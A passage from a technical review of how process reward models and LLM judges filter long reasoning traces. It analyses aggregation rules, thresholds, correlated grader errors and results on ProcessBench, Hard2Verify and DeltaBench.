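If each good step scores g = 0.95 and the one bad step scores b = 0.10, the mean is 0.865 for a 10-step trace and 0.94 for a 100-step trace. A filter that drops traces with a mean below 0.90 will catch this flaw in a trace of up to 16 steps and miss it in any longer one. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general form. Adding m steps with average score r′ to a trace of k steps with mean r̄ changes the mean by m(r′ − r̄)/(k + m). Adding 90 good steps to the 10-step trace therefore raises its mean by 0.077 without correcting the error.

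This result holds whether or not step errors are independent, but it assumes that a trace has only one low score, however long it is. If one step in ten is bad instead, the mean stays at 0.865 at every length. The result also assumes that the grader returns to high scores after the error. A PRM trained on labels like those of Uesato and colleagues, which count every step after a major mistake as incorrect, should keep giving low scores. If the mistake comes at step 50 of 100 and every score from then on is 0.10, the mean is 0.52, and the filter drops the trace.

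As traces grow, then, the two rules fail in opposite directions:

| Steps | Clean traces that the minimum rule rejects (a = 1%) | Mean score of a trace with one bad step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.865 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.897 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.942 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.946 |

Best-of-N comparisons show little sign of this. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), which ranks solutions to mathematics problems, the mean did slightly better than the minimum. The paper uses the minimum anyway because a single error invalidates a proof.

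### What a length-adjusted threshold can repair

Under the minimum rule, a developer can hold the false-alarm rate for whole traces at 10% by lowering the threshold for longer traces. For a trace of n steps, the Šidák correction sets the false-alarm rate per step at 1 − 0.9^(1/n), which is 0.66% at 16 steps, 0.11% at 100 and 0.05% at 200. The Bonferroni correction divides 10% by n and gives nearly the same values. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) prefers Bonferroni because it holds however the steps depend on one another, while Šidák is exact only if they are independent.

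Either correction reduces false alarms, but a lower threshold also lets more bad steps through. How many depends on how much the scores of good and bad steps overlap, and only a better grader can reduce that overlap. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the grader catches 60% of bad steps at a false-alarm rate of 1%, then the adjusted thresholds catch 54% of bad steps in 16-step traces, 31% in 100-step traces and 24% in 200-step traces.

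A developer can also set the threshold without a formula, by taking a sample of clean traces of similar length, recording the lowest step score in each, and using the tenth percentile of those minima. About 10% of new clean traces will then fall below the threshold, however the steps depend on each other. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) similarly calibrates step scores on whole traces. It allows any dependence between steps within a trace, but the calibration traces must resemble the new ones, with the same model, prompt, annotation protocol and kind of task. *E-valuator* (2025) controls the false-alarm rate over an agent's whole run while the scores are still coming in. A guarantee about false alarms doesn't extend to the catch rate, which still depends on the grader.

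The mean rule is harder to repair. At 100 steps the single bad step lowers the mean by only 0.0085, so the threshold would have to sit just below 0.95, and the means of clean traces also vary. If step scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of n scores has a standard deviation of 0.1/√n. The bad step's effect is 2.7 times this noise at 10 steps but only 0.85 times at 100, because the effect falls as 1/n and the noise only as 1/√n. At 100 steps, no threshold can reliably separate traces with one bad step from clean ones.

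The product rule has the same trade-off. Like the minimum rule, it penalizes long traces. A clean trace whose steps all score 0.95 has a product of 0.60 at 10 steps and 0.006 at 100, so any fixed threshold eventually rejects long traces. Taking the n-th root, which gives the geometric mean, removes this penalty. But one step at 0.10 then lowers the score of a 100-step trace only from 0.95 to 0.93, so the geometric mean, like the arithmetic mean, can hide a single bad step in a long trace.

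In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) ranked 32 candidate solutions to each of 500 competition problems by the product and by the geometric mean of the same Qwen PRM step scores. The two rules picked different solutions on 216 problems, but the product's picks had the right answer on 372 problems and the geometric mean's on 369. Changing the rule can therefore change which traces rank first while barely affecting best-of-N accuracy.

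### From error rates to a filtered corpus

Let π be the share of flawed traces before filtering, the base rate. The filter flags πC of the corpus correctly and (1 − π)F by mistake, so

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi C}{\pi C+(1-\pi)F}$$

It keeps π(1 − C) flawed traces and (1 − π)(1 − F) good ones, so the share of flawed traces afterwards is

$$\pi'=\frac{\pi(1-C)}{\pi(1-C)+(1-\pi)(1-F)}$$

Suppose a filter with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% is applied to a corpus of 800,000 traces, about the size of DeepSeek's. If 20% of the traces are flawed, the filter removes 96,000 flawed traces and 64,000 good ones. Its precision is 60%, and the flawed share drops from 20% to 10%. If only 1% are flawed, it removes 4,800 flawed traces and 79,200 good ones. Its precision is then 5.7%, and the flawed share drops from 1% to about 0.45%. In both cases filtering multiplies the ratio of flawed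 to good traces by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, but the number of good traces lost per flawed trace removed rises from less than one to more than sixteen.

These formulas use only average rates, so they don't require independence. However, C and F must come from traces like those in the corpus. For example, a catch rate measured before a final-answer check may be too high for the flawed traces that pass that check.

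Generating replacements for the rejected traces restores the quantity but not the quality. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyses a system that draws N candidates for a problem and submits a random one from those that a verifier accepts. If a candidate is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts correct candidates at rate τ and wrong ones at rate f, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

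$$S_N=\frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),\qquad s=\tau p+f(1-p)$$

With more candidates, the verifier is more likely to accept at least one, but S_N never rises above τp/s, the precision of acceptance. For p = 80%, τ = 90% and f = 40%, the limit is 90%, which matches the example above, where 10% of the remaining traces were flawed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) earlier established such a limit for code that has to pass imperfect unit tests.

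The base rate also varies from problem to problem. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) considers a verifier that accepts every correct solution and a share ε of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem with probability α, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong is (1 − α)ε/(α + (1 − α)ε). If ε is 5%, this share is 0.6% on a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 49% on one it solves 5% of the time. When human experts rechecked accepted solutions for the paper, they found more wrong ones on problems that had taken the model more attempts. Even with a corpus-wide average of 0.45%, the share could therefore be much higher among the hardest problems.

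A second pass with another grader could remove more of the flawed traces. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, each check whose errors are conditionally independent multiplies the odds by a further constant factor. Under that condition, a second filter with the same error rates would cut the flawed share from 0.45% to 0.20%, but it would also discard another tenth of the good traces.

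### When a grader repeats its errors

Errors within a trace are probably not independent. A PRM scores each step with all the earlier ones in its input, so misreading step 3 can affect every later score. *CoLD* (2025) also describes a bias in PRMs towards longer steps, whether or not they are correct. A model that writes long steps usually does so throughout a trace, so this bias can affect many of its steps. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between an answer checker's failures on eight responses to one prompt, though the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it.

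Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what correlation does to a series of checks that an answer must all pass. His model concerns repeated checks of one answer, but the algebra also fits the steps of a trace if each trace has its own false-alarm rate A, with average a across traces. The filter then rejects a clean trace with probability

$$F=1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-A)^n\right]\le 1-(1-a)^n$$

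Independence is therefore the worst case for a given average. If A follows a beta distribution, as in Han's worked cases, a single number ρ, the correlation between two verdicts on the same trace, determines how far F falls. With a at 1%:

| Steps | Independent errors | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15% | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 21% | 9% |
| 200 | 87% | 25% | 10% |

None of these studies measures ρ for the steps of a reasoning trace, so we don't know which column applies to a real grader. Even a weak correlation would make the 87% figure far too pessimistic. The table also assumes that *a* stays the same at every length, but a related error rate changed with length in *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges on recordings of computer use. The share of failed runs that the judges accepted rose from 20% to 37% past 16 steps.

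The grader raises as many false alarms per step as before, but they are now concentrated in fewer traces. Han gives valid but unidiomatic code and unusual phrasing as examples of answers that verifiers systematically reject. Such a filter may remove a whole style of sound reasoning even though its overall false-alarm rate looks acceptable.

Correlation makes the mean rule worse because the noise in the mean no longer averages out. Its variance is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. For the 100-step trace above, a ρ of 0.1 reduces the effect of the bad step from 0.85 to 0.26 standard deviations of that noise.

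Across a corpus, errors that a grader always misses are the more serious problem. A grader with a 60% catch rate might catch six in ten flawed traces of every kind, or it might catch some kinds every time and others never. In the corpus with a 1% base rate, 3,200 flawed traces remain either way. But in the second case, all of them might divide by x without checking that x is not zero, and rerunning the same grader would remove none. Han calls such errors a blind spot. If blind-spot errors make up a share w of the wrong answers, and p₀ is the initial share of correct answers, no number of checks can raise the share of correct answers above p₀/(p₀ + (1 − p₀)w).

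The independence assumption is still common. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) has a judge check each trace three times and states that the probability of wrongly accepting a trace on all three checks scales as the cube of the single-check rate. For a single-check rate of 30%, this gives 2.7%, but Han's model with ρ = 0.3 gives 9.5%.

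Different judges share errors as well. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where φ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2. These items are much shorter than reasoning traces, but Iyengar reports something similar in mathematics, where a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition problems fooled at least six of eight judges.

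Under those conditions, a majority vote can even lower precision. This happens whenever the vote increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. Iyengar found that real judges met this condition on the competition problems but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Han advises making the checks less alike by changing the model family, the medium or the source of evidence. Changing the model family alone may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and neither model family, prompt style nor training seed explained their shared errors. The error correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in training seed and averaged 0.24 between different models, so switching models removes some of the overlap but leaves most of it. A program that recalculates a result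 uses a different source of evidence, and is the more promising second check for any step that code can test.

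## Error rates on human-annotated solutions and long traces

The calculations in the previous section used assumed error rates. To measure real error rates, researchers pay experts to mark the wrong steps in a set of solutions, then compare a grader's verdicts with those marks. Two of these benchmarks, ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, contain written solutions that average fewer than ten steps. DeltaBench is closer to what a trace filter processes because it contains raw traces that average more than 4,000 tokens. However, its published results cover older graders.

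### Finding the first wrong step

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder competition sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, and the team picked equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. The models split their work into paragraphs inconsistently, so the team used another model to re-split it into steps of similar scope. Solutions average about five steps on GSM8K and nearly nine on OlympiadBench.

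Annotators with doctoral-level training then marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as sound. Missing conditions and missing justifications counted as errors, as did wrong calculations and invalid deductions. The team kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed on it. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly for lack of agreement. Annotators disagreed more about flawed solutions. On Omni-MATH, the first three agreed on about 80% of the sound solutions but only 48% of the flawed ones. Since the benchmark leaves out the solutions that divided experts, graders probably do better on it than they would on an unselected corpus.

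One problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then applies the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to get cos 28°, but the correct answer is 152. The error is plausible because the subtraction is correct and the rule differs from the true identity, cos θ = −cos(180° − θ), only by a minus sign. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, found the error by testing θ = 30°, for which the two sides of the rule have opposite signs.

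The benchmark's F1 score differs from the F1 defined earlier. Let A_f be the share of flawed solutions for which the grader names exactly the right step, and A_s the share of sound solutions that it passes. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1^{\text{PB}} = \frac{2A_fA_s}{A_f+A_s}$$

A_s is one minus the false-alarm rate. A_f can be lower than the share of flawed solutions a filter would catch, because flagging the wrong step counts as a failure here, even though a filter would still drop the solution. The score doesn't depend on the share of flawed solutions in the test set.

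| Grader | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (PRM) | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (PRM) | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (PRM, human labels) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (judge) | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
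| QwQ-32B-Preview (judge) | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini (judge) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

All of these graders do worse on competition problems than on GSM8K, and Skywork-PRM-7B drops the most. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels drops much less. They attribute the other PRMs' weakness to synthetic labels, such as Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels. o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scores highest by a clear margin, even though its score comes from a single run and the open judges' scores come from a majority vote over eight runs.

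PRMs have since caught up with most of these judges. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which Zhang and colleagues trained on labels that two automatic methods agreed on, scores 78.3. Progress among PRMs seems to have been slow after that. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several newer training methods, and a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM model from early 2025 still has the best overall score. The paper attributes this to the large amount of step-level supervision in the model's training.

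Flawed solutions are harder to assess than correct ones. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a prompted judge had relatively low accuracy on flawed solutions, and its accuracy fell further on the harder subsets. A PRM trained without step labels beat that judge by 8 F1 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Annotators also found a wrong step in some solutions with the right final answer: 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These figures estimate the base rate of flawed solutions after a final-answer check. The rate rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the rest.

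A filter's results depend on these shares. The filter from the previous section has a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. On the GSM8K solutions that pass a final-answer check, 18% of its flags would be right, and removing the flagged solutions would lower the flawed share from 3.5% to 1.6%. On the Omni-MATH solutions that pass, 87% of its flags would be right, but 32% of the solutions it kept would still be flawed.

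The solutions come from models of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generations. A stronger teacher may make fewer such errors on the same problems, but developers tend to give stronger teachers harder problems, and the share depends heavily on difficulty. It also depends on how strictly solutions are judged, and here a solution that only omits a necessary justification counts as flawed.

### Proofs written by frontier models

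*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built from 80 problems from recent olympiads and the Putnam competition. It keeps 200 of the solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to these problems, with 1,860 steps in total. More than three quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, so a grader usually can't rely on a known final answer.

The 52 annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and 63 minutes to review one. They accepted a step only if its calculation was right, it followed from earlier correct steps, and it met the conditions of any theorem it used, so a step that built on a wrong step counted as wrong even if its own logic was sound. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong. The published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions have no wrong steps.

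Pandit and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive class. The table converts their figures for some of the 29 graders into catch rates and false-alarm rates. A solution counts as flagged if the grader flags any of its steps.

| Grader | Catch rate, steps | False alarms, steps | Catch rate, solutions | False alarms, solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 6% | 94% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 12% | 91% | 19% |
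| gpt-oss-120B | 62% | 5% | 80% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 3% | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 10% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 22% | 11% | 78% | 44% |

The weaker judges fail by passing nearly everything. Llama-3.3-70B caught only 16% of the flawed solutions, and its score for locating the first error was 2.5, compared with 58.0 on ProcessBench. This kind of failure is easy to overlook in a real corpus because the filter would discard few traces and so draw few complaints about false alarms.

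The PRM errs in the other direction, rejecting 44% of sound solutions. It also rejects 78% of flawed solutions, close to gpt-oss-120B's rate, but it recognises only 22% of wrong steps, so many of its correct rejections are probably based on false alarms about good steps. If 20% of the traces in a corpus were flawed, a filter with the PRM's error rates would discard half the corpus, and 9% of the remaining traces would be flawed. With GPT-5's rates, it would discard 30% and leave 1.8% flawed. The PRM's percentages are consistent with a test on 100 solutions of which only 18 were sound, so the 44% figure is a rough estimate.

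GPT-5 and the PRM both raise false alarms on fewer sound solutions than their step-level rates would predict if errors were independent across steps. With an average of 9.3 steps per solution, independent errors would lead GPT-5 to raise false alarms on about 42% of sound solutions, but the measured figure is 14%. For the PRM, the predicted figure is 64% and the measured figure is 44%. Either false alarms cluster in certain solutions, as the correlated model predicts, or they fall mainly on the good steps of flawed solutions, but the published rates do not distinguish between these explanations.

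With the same task and scoring formula, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B drops from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 leads with 69.7. Prompting for a verdict on every step and taking the first "no" as the answer raises GPT-5 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowers ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2 to 33.6. The better prompt therefore depends on the judge. It also depends on the material. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), a stricter prompt optimised for ProcessBench, with an instruction to be as critical as possible, did not improve Qwen3-8B on Hard2Verify.

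gpt-oss-20B gained more from additional reasoning than from majority voting. Its step-level score (the harmonic mean of its accuracy on right and wrong steps) rose from 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting to 70.9 at its highest. Majority votes over as many as 16 runs at the lowest setting barely changed the score, as would be expected if the runs miss the same errors.

Pandit and colleagues also examined the errors that Seed-OSS-36B missed on olympiad problems and found that it repeatedly accepted claims the solution had only partly justified. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved an equality at a single point and then used it as an identity between polynomials. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 had left out a branch of a case analysis. Both errors are easy to miss because what the solution does prove is correct, and to find the gap a grader has to compare it with what the solution needed to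 prove.

### Later tests on research mathematics

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues reran Hard2Verify with GPT-5.4 mini in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026). With an ordinary judge prompt, the model found around 90% of the wrong steps when the team combined the flags from eight runs. Combining flags can only add false alarms, so this figure is not comparable with GPT-5's 79% from one run.

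They instead have the model rewrite the proof as a series of modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the conclusions it relies on from other modules are correct. In a final call, the model decides which of the problems it found matter and assigns them to steps of the original proof. On Hard2Verify, this method found about as many wrong steps as the ordinary prompt but flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof.

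An olympiad problem shows why the rewriting can help. A proof establishes that a set S cannot contain both d and −d, and a later lemma uses this as if all nonzero elements of S had the same sign. This does not follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The two statements may be far apart in a long proof, but the module for the lemma puts them side by side, and the judge detected the mismatch.

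Errors in research mathematics remain much harder to detect. Barkallah and colleagues collected 109 known errors from 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a stated lemma, theorem or proposition. Even with eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of these errors under either method. It also reported several errors per paper that matched no known error. Some of these may be real mistakes that the authors never disclosed, so the measured precision is only a lower bound.

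A second set avoids this problem by using reports from expert referees on AI-written proofs of unpublished research problems. On these, GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt found 54% of the errors, and 76% of the errors it reported matched one from the referees. The modular method raised the share found to 66% at about the same precision, and further runs raised it to 71%. To count as a match, a report had to explain what was wrong as well as where, a stricter standard than Hard2Verify's. The set is very small, with 24 errors in 13 flawed proofs, and its three sound proofs are too few to give a useful estimate of how often the judge rejects a sound proof.

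These sets are all mathematical. For *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people annotate traces of ten models reasoning over a supplied text. They label deductive errors separately from statements the text does not support. They report that current models could improve considerably at finding either kind, and that steps can depart from the text even when the final answer is right.

### How DeltaBench labels long traces

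DeltaBench, from He and colleagues, contains 1,236 long traces that QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking generated for questions from public datasets. Of these, 562 are on mathematics, 373 on programming, 154 on physics, chemistry and biology, and 147 on general reasoning. The average trace has 4,418 tokens and the longest has 13,246.

Marking every paragraph of such a trace would be slow, and many paragraphs do little on their own. The team therefore split each trace at blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections (16 per trace on average), each covering one sub-task. For each section, annotators recorded whether it

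- introduced a new strategy;
- was useful for reaching the right answer;
- contained an error, and if so where it began and how to correct it;
- contained a reflection on earlier work, and whether that reflection was correct.

Three people annotated each trace and two reviewed it, at a cost of about $15 per trace, and another group made spot checks. Annotators considered 27% of the sections redundant and about two thirds of the reflections useless. These figures come from a selected sample, because the team first checked the final answers with rules, test programs and language models, and gave the annotators only the traces that were likely to be wrong.

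That selection limits what DeltaBench can show about filtering after a final-answer check, because the benchmark contains few, if any, traces with right answers. It also contains too few clean traces to measure how often a grader would reject one. It does measure how well a grader can separate bad sections from good ones within traces that have gone wrong.

To turn PRM scores into verdicts, He and colleagues needed a threshold. They suspected that one set on short solutions would not carry over to long traces, so they derived it from the scores on DeltaBench itself:

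$$t=\mu-\sigma$$

Here μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation across the dataset, and any section that scores below t counts as an error. If the mean were 0.80 and the standard deviation 0.25, the rule would flag sections below 0.55. The rule adapts to PRMs whose scores run high or low, but the number of flags depends on the shape of the score distribution. If the scores follow a bell curve, the rule flags about 16% of sections whether 5% or 30% of them are wrong.

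### What graders found in the long traces

He and colleagues prompted the judges to list every wrong section. In this table, recall is the catch rate for sections.

| Grader | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-128k (judge) | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini (judge) | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (PRM) | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
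| DeepSeek-R1 (judge) | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| o1-preview (judge) | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (PRM) | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| o1-mini (judge) | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 |
| Skywork-o1-Qwen-2.5-7B (PRM) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

GPT-4-turbo, the best grader, missed more than 40% of the wrong sections, and over 60% of the sections it flagged were correct. The results are slightly better for filtering whole traces, since one flag is enough to reject a trace. GPT-4-turbo identified at least one real error in 69% of the traces, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-R1.

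Surprisingly, o1-mini trails GPT-4o by 11 points here, after beating it by 26 on ProcessBench. The larger Qwen PRM also does worse than the smaller one. He and colleagues examined the failures and found that o1-preview often assumed a trace was correct without checking it properly, while DeepSeek-R1 often did not follow the grading instructions. Small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 tended to answer the question instead of grading the trace. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how these models responded to the prompt. A developer who picks a judge by its results on short solutions could pick the wrong one for long traces.

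The PRM results depend strongly on the threshold. When He and colleagues instead set it at the fifth percentile of all scores, recall for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rose to 73.9% and its F1 to 46.5, above GPT-4-turbo's. They consider this an overestimate, because the rule forces the PRM to mark a fixed proportion as wrong. It is also unclear what the percentile refers to, since flagging five percent of the sections would give fewer than one flag per trace, too few to produce this recall at a precision of only 40%.

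Another measurement avoids thresholds by ranking the sections of each trace by score. The lowest-scoring section contained a real error in 49% of traces for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 41% for the 72B version. Under the minimum rule, that section's score alone determines whether the trace is kept, so even the better PRM, the 7B version, would reject one of these traces because of a good section about half the time.

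The graders were best at finding calculation errors and generally worst at finding strategy errors, in which the model chooses an unsuitable approach. DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. The errors in a stronger teacher's traces may be mainly the kinds that graders detect least well. Calculation errors accounted for 17.9% of the errors in QwQ-32B-Preview's traces but only 3.1% of those in DeepSeek-R1's, where flawed reasoning was the most common type, at 22.7%.

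The newest of these graders date from early 2025. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) includes a later test on DeltaBench, but with two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-4B. *ReasoningLens* (2026) has a newer set of long traces, but the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Neither paper gives an error rate for current frontier models on natural errors in raw traces, so GPT-5's results on written proofs are only indirect evidence of how well it would filter traces.

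### The effect of length

He et al. compared the judges' and PRMs' scores across traces of different lengths. The judges did well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens but markedly worse on those of 4,000 to 7,000, a range that includes the average DeepSeek training sample (5,355 tokens). The PRMs' scores stayed fairly level at every length but were lower overall. He et al. attribute the difference to the fact that a PRM scores sections in sequence, whereas the judge processes the entire trace and then lists the errors.

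Some decline would occur even if length had no effect on the judge. Suppose a judge catches 60% of bad sections and flags 10% of good ones. In a trace with one bad section out of 16, it makes 0.6 correct flags and 1.5 false ones on average, for an F1 of 39%. With one bad section out of 32, it averages 3.1 false flags and the F1 drops to 26%. But the same arithmetic applies to PRMs, whose scores did not fall much, so it probably doesn't explain the judges' whole decline. Longer traces may also come from harder problems, which DeltaBench's comparison does not rule out.

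In *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, GPT-4o-mini did poorly on DeltaBench when it judged whole traces at once. It did best as part of ARES, a method that tests whether each claim follows from earlier ones. The researchers suspect that long traces confuse a judge that has to assess everything together. Checking claim by claim helped Qwen3-4B little, because the model often accepted whatever claim came next.

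*AgentProcessBench* (2026) contains recordings of models using tools to carry out tasks. On the longest quarter of these recordings, graders became worse at judging single steps and much worse at locating the first error. Gemini's performance also declined substantially when it answered directly, but remained fairly stable with its reasoning mode on. Long inputs may therefore be less of a problem for newer reasoning judges than DeltaBench suggests, although recordings of tool use differ from long mathematical reasoning.

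### Why the F1 scores are not comparable

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench and 26.4 on DeltaBench, but this 52-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of long traces. ProcessBench tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step, while DeltaBench tests whether it can find every wrong section. The benchmarks also use different threshold rules for PRMs.

The formulas alone can produce a large gap. ProcessBench combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, so its score doesn't depend on how common flawed solutions are. DeltaBench combines recall with precision, which falls when errors are rare. The invented grader above, with its 60% catch rate and 10% false-alarm rate, gets 72% if the ProcessBench formula is applied to single sections. With the same rates, the DeltaBench formula gives it 39% on a trace with one bad section out of 16.

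DeltaBench's F1 also cannot be calculated from the recall and precision in its table, because He and colleagues calculate F1 for each trace and then average the results. GPT-4-turbo's recall of 57.2 and precision of 37.4 have a harmonic mean of 45.2, but its reported F1 is 40.8.

Hard2Verify uses the ProcessBench formula, which Pandit and colleagues call "balanced F1" to avoid this confusion. First-error scores on the two benchmarks therefore use the same metric, though the problems and annotation rules differ. Between ProcessBench and DeltaBench, only the graders' rankings can be compared, and even those depend on the prompts and thresholds as well as the length of the text.

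### Models as graders of their own traces

On DeltaBench, all three models that generated the traces were worse at finding errors in their own traces than in the others'. DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own traces. This matters to developers who distil a strong model and may want to use the same model as the judge.

This may have more to do with which traces are hard to grade than with self-grading. DeepSeek-R1's traces contain few calculation errors, so any judge might find them difficult. Hard2Verify provides a partial check, because GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each graded solutions by all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's. All three graders, including Claude, caught the largest share of errors in Claude's solutions. At least in this comparison, which model wrote the solution seems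 to matter more than whether that model is also the judge.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were, however, each more likely to pass a correct step if they had written it themselves. Gemini passed 93% of its own correct steps but 85% of GPT-5's. A filter applied to traces from several teachers could therefore discard more good traces from some teachers than from others.

### Errors that the trace later corrects

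Self-corrections make raw traces harder to label than written solutions. ProcessBench avoids part of the problem by stopping at the first error. Zheng and colleagues point out that the correctness of later steps is debatable, since a valid deduction from a wrong value is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. In a raw trace, stopping at the first error would ignore everything after the first false start.

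*Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes two rules for the remaining steps. A step that builds on an earlier mistake is also wrong, which the paper calls error propagation. A step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is right, which it calls error cessation. Suppose that a model works on the tiling problem for a floor of 4 by 6 metres and corrects itself halfway. Three rules then give three sets of labels:

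| Step | Uesato and colleagues | *Beyond the First Error* | *OPV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The number of tiles equals the area. | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. The area is 2 × (4 + 6) = 20. | wrong | wrong | correct, because revised later |
| 3. Twenty tiles cost £100. | wrong | wrong | correct, because revised later |
| 4. Wait, that's the perimeter. The area is 4 × 6 = 24. | wrong | correct | correct |
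| 5. Twenty-four tiles cost £120. | wrong | correct | correct |

A grader that flags steps 2 and 3 agrees fully with the middle column. It raises two false alarms when measured against the last column and misses two wrong steps when measured against the first. Xie and colleagues agree with the middle column on step 2, since their label repair keeps a step marked as wrong even if the continuation later corrects it. DeltaBench's annotators recorded whether a section contains an error, so an error that the trace later corrected presumably still counts.

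Such cases are common. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) uses language models to map which steps of a trace depend on which others. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, most errors played no part in deriving the final answer, and the finding held when a different model did the mapping. The researchers checked a sample of these unused errors by hand and found that the model had switched to a different strategy in 40% of cases, explicitly corrected the mistake in 33%, and rejected the assumption behind it in 10%. Any trace containing such an error would fail the strict standard of *Right Is Not Enough*.

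Human annotators may struggle to follow how the steps in a long trace depend on each other. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who inspected long traces described them as repetitive and badly organised, and found it hard to connect premises with conclusions once the reasoning branched or corrected itself. Annotators can therefore disagree about whether a mistake was ever repaired, even if they agree on the labelling rule.

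*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) outlines a way to represent corrections. It treats a trace as a graph that the model builds as it writes. Each node is a statement, with links leading to it from the statements that support it. When the model corrects itself, it changes or deletes nodes. A grader would then assess the graph at each point instead of every sentence the model wrote. In the tiling example, the graph contains an error after step 2 and none after step 4. The paper presents this as a conceptual extension of a method for sequential solutions, and a working grader would first have to recognise which statements each correction replaces.

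## Tests with deliberately altered steps

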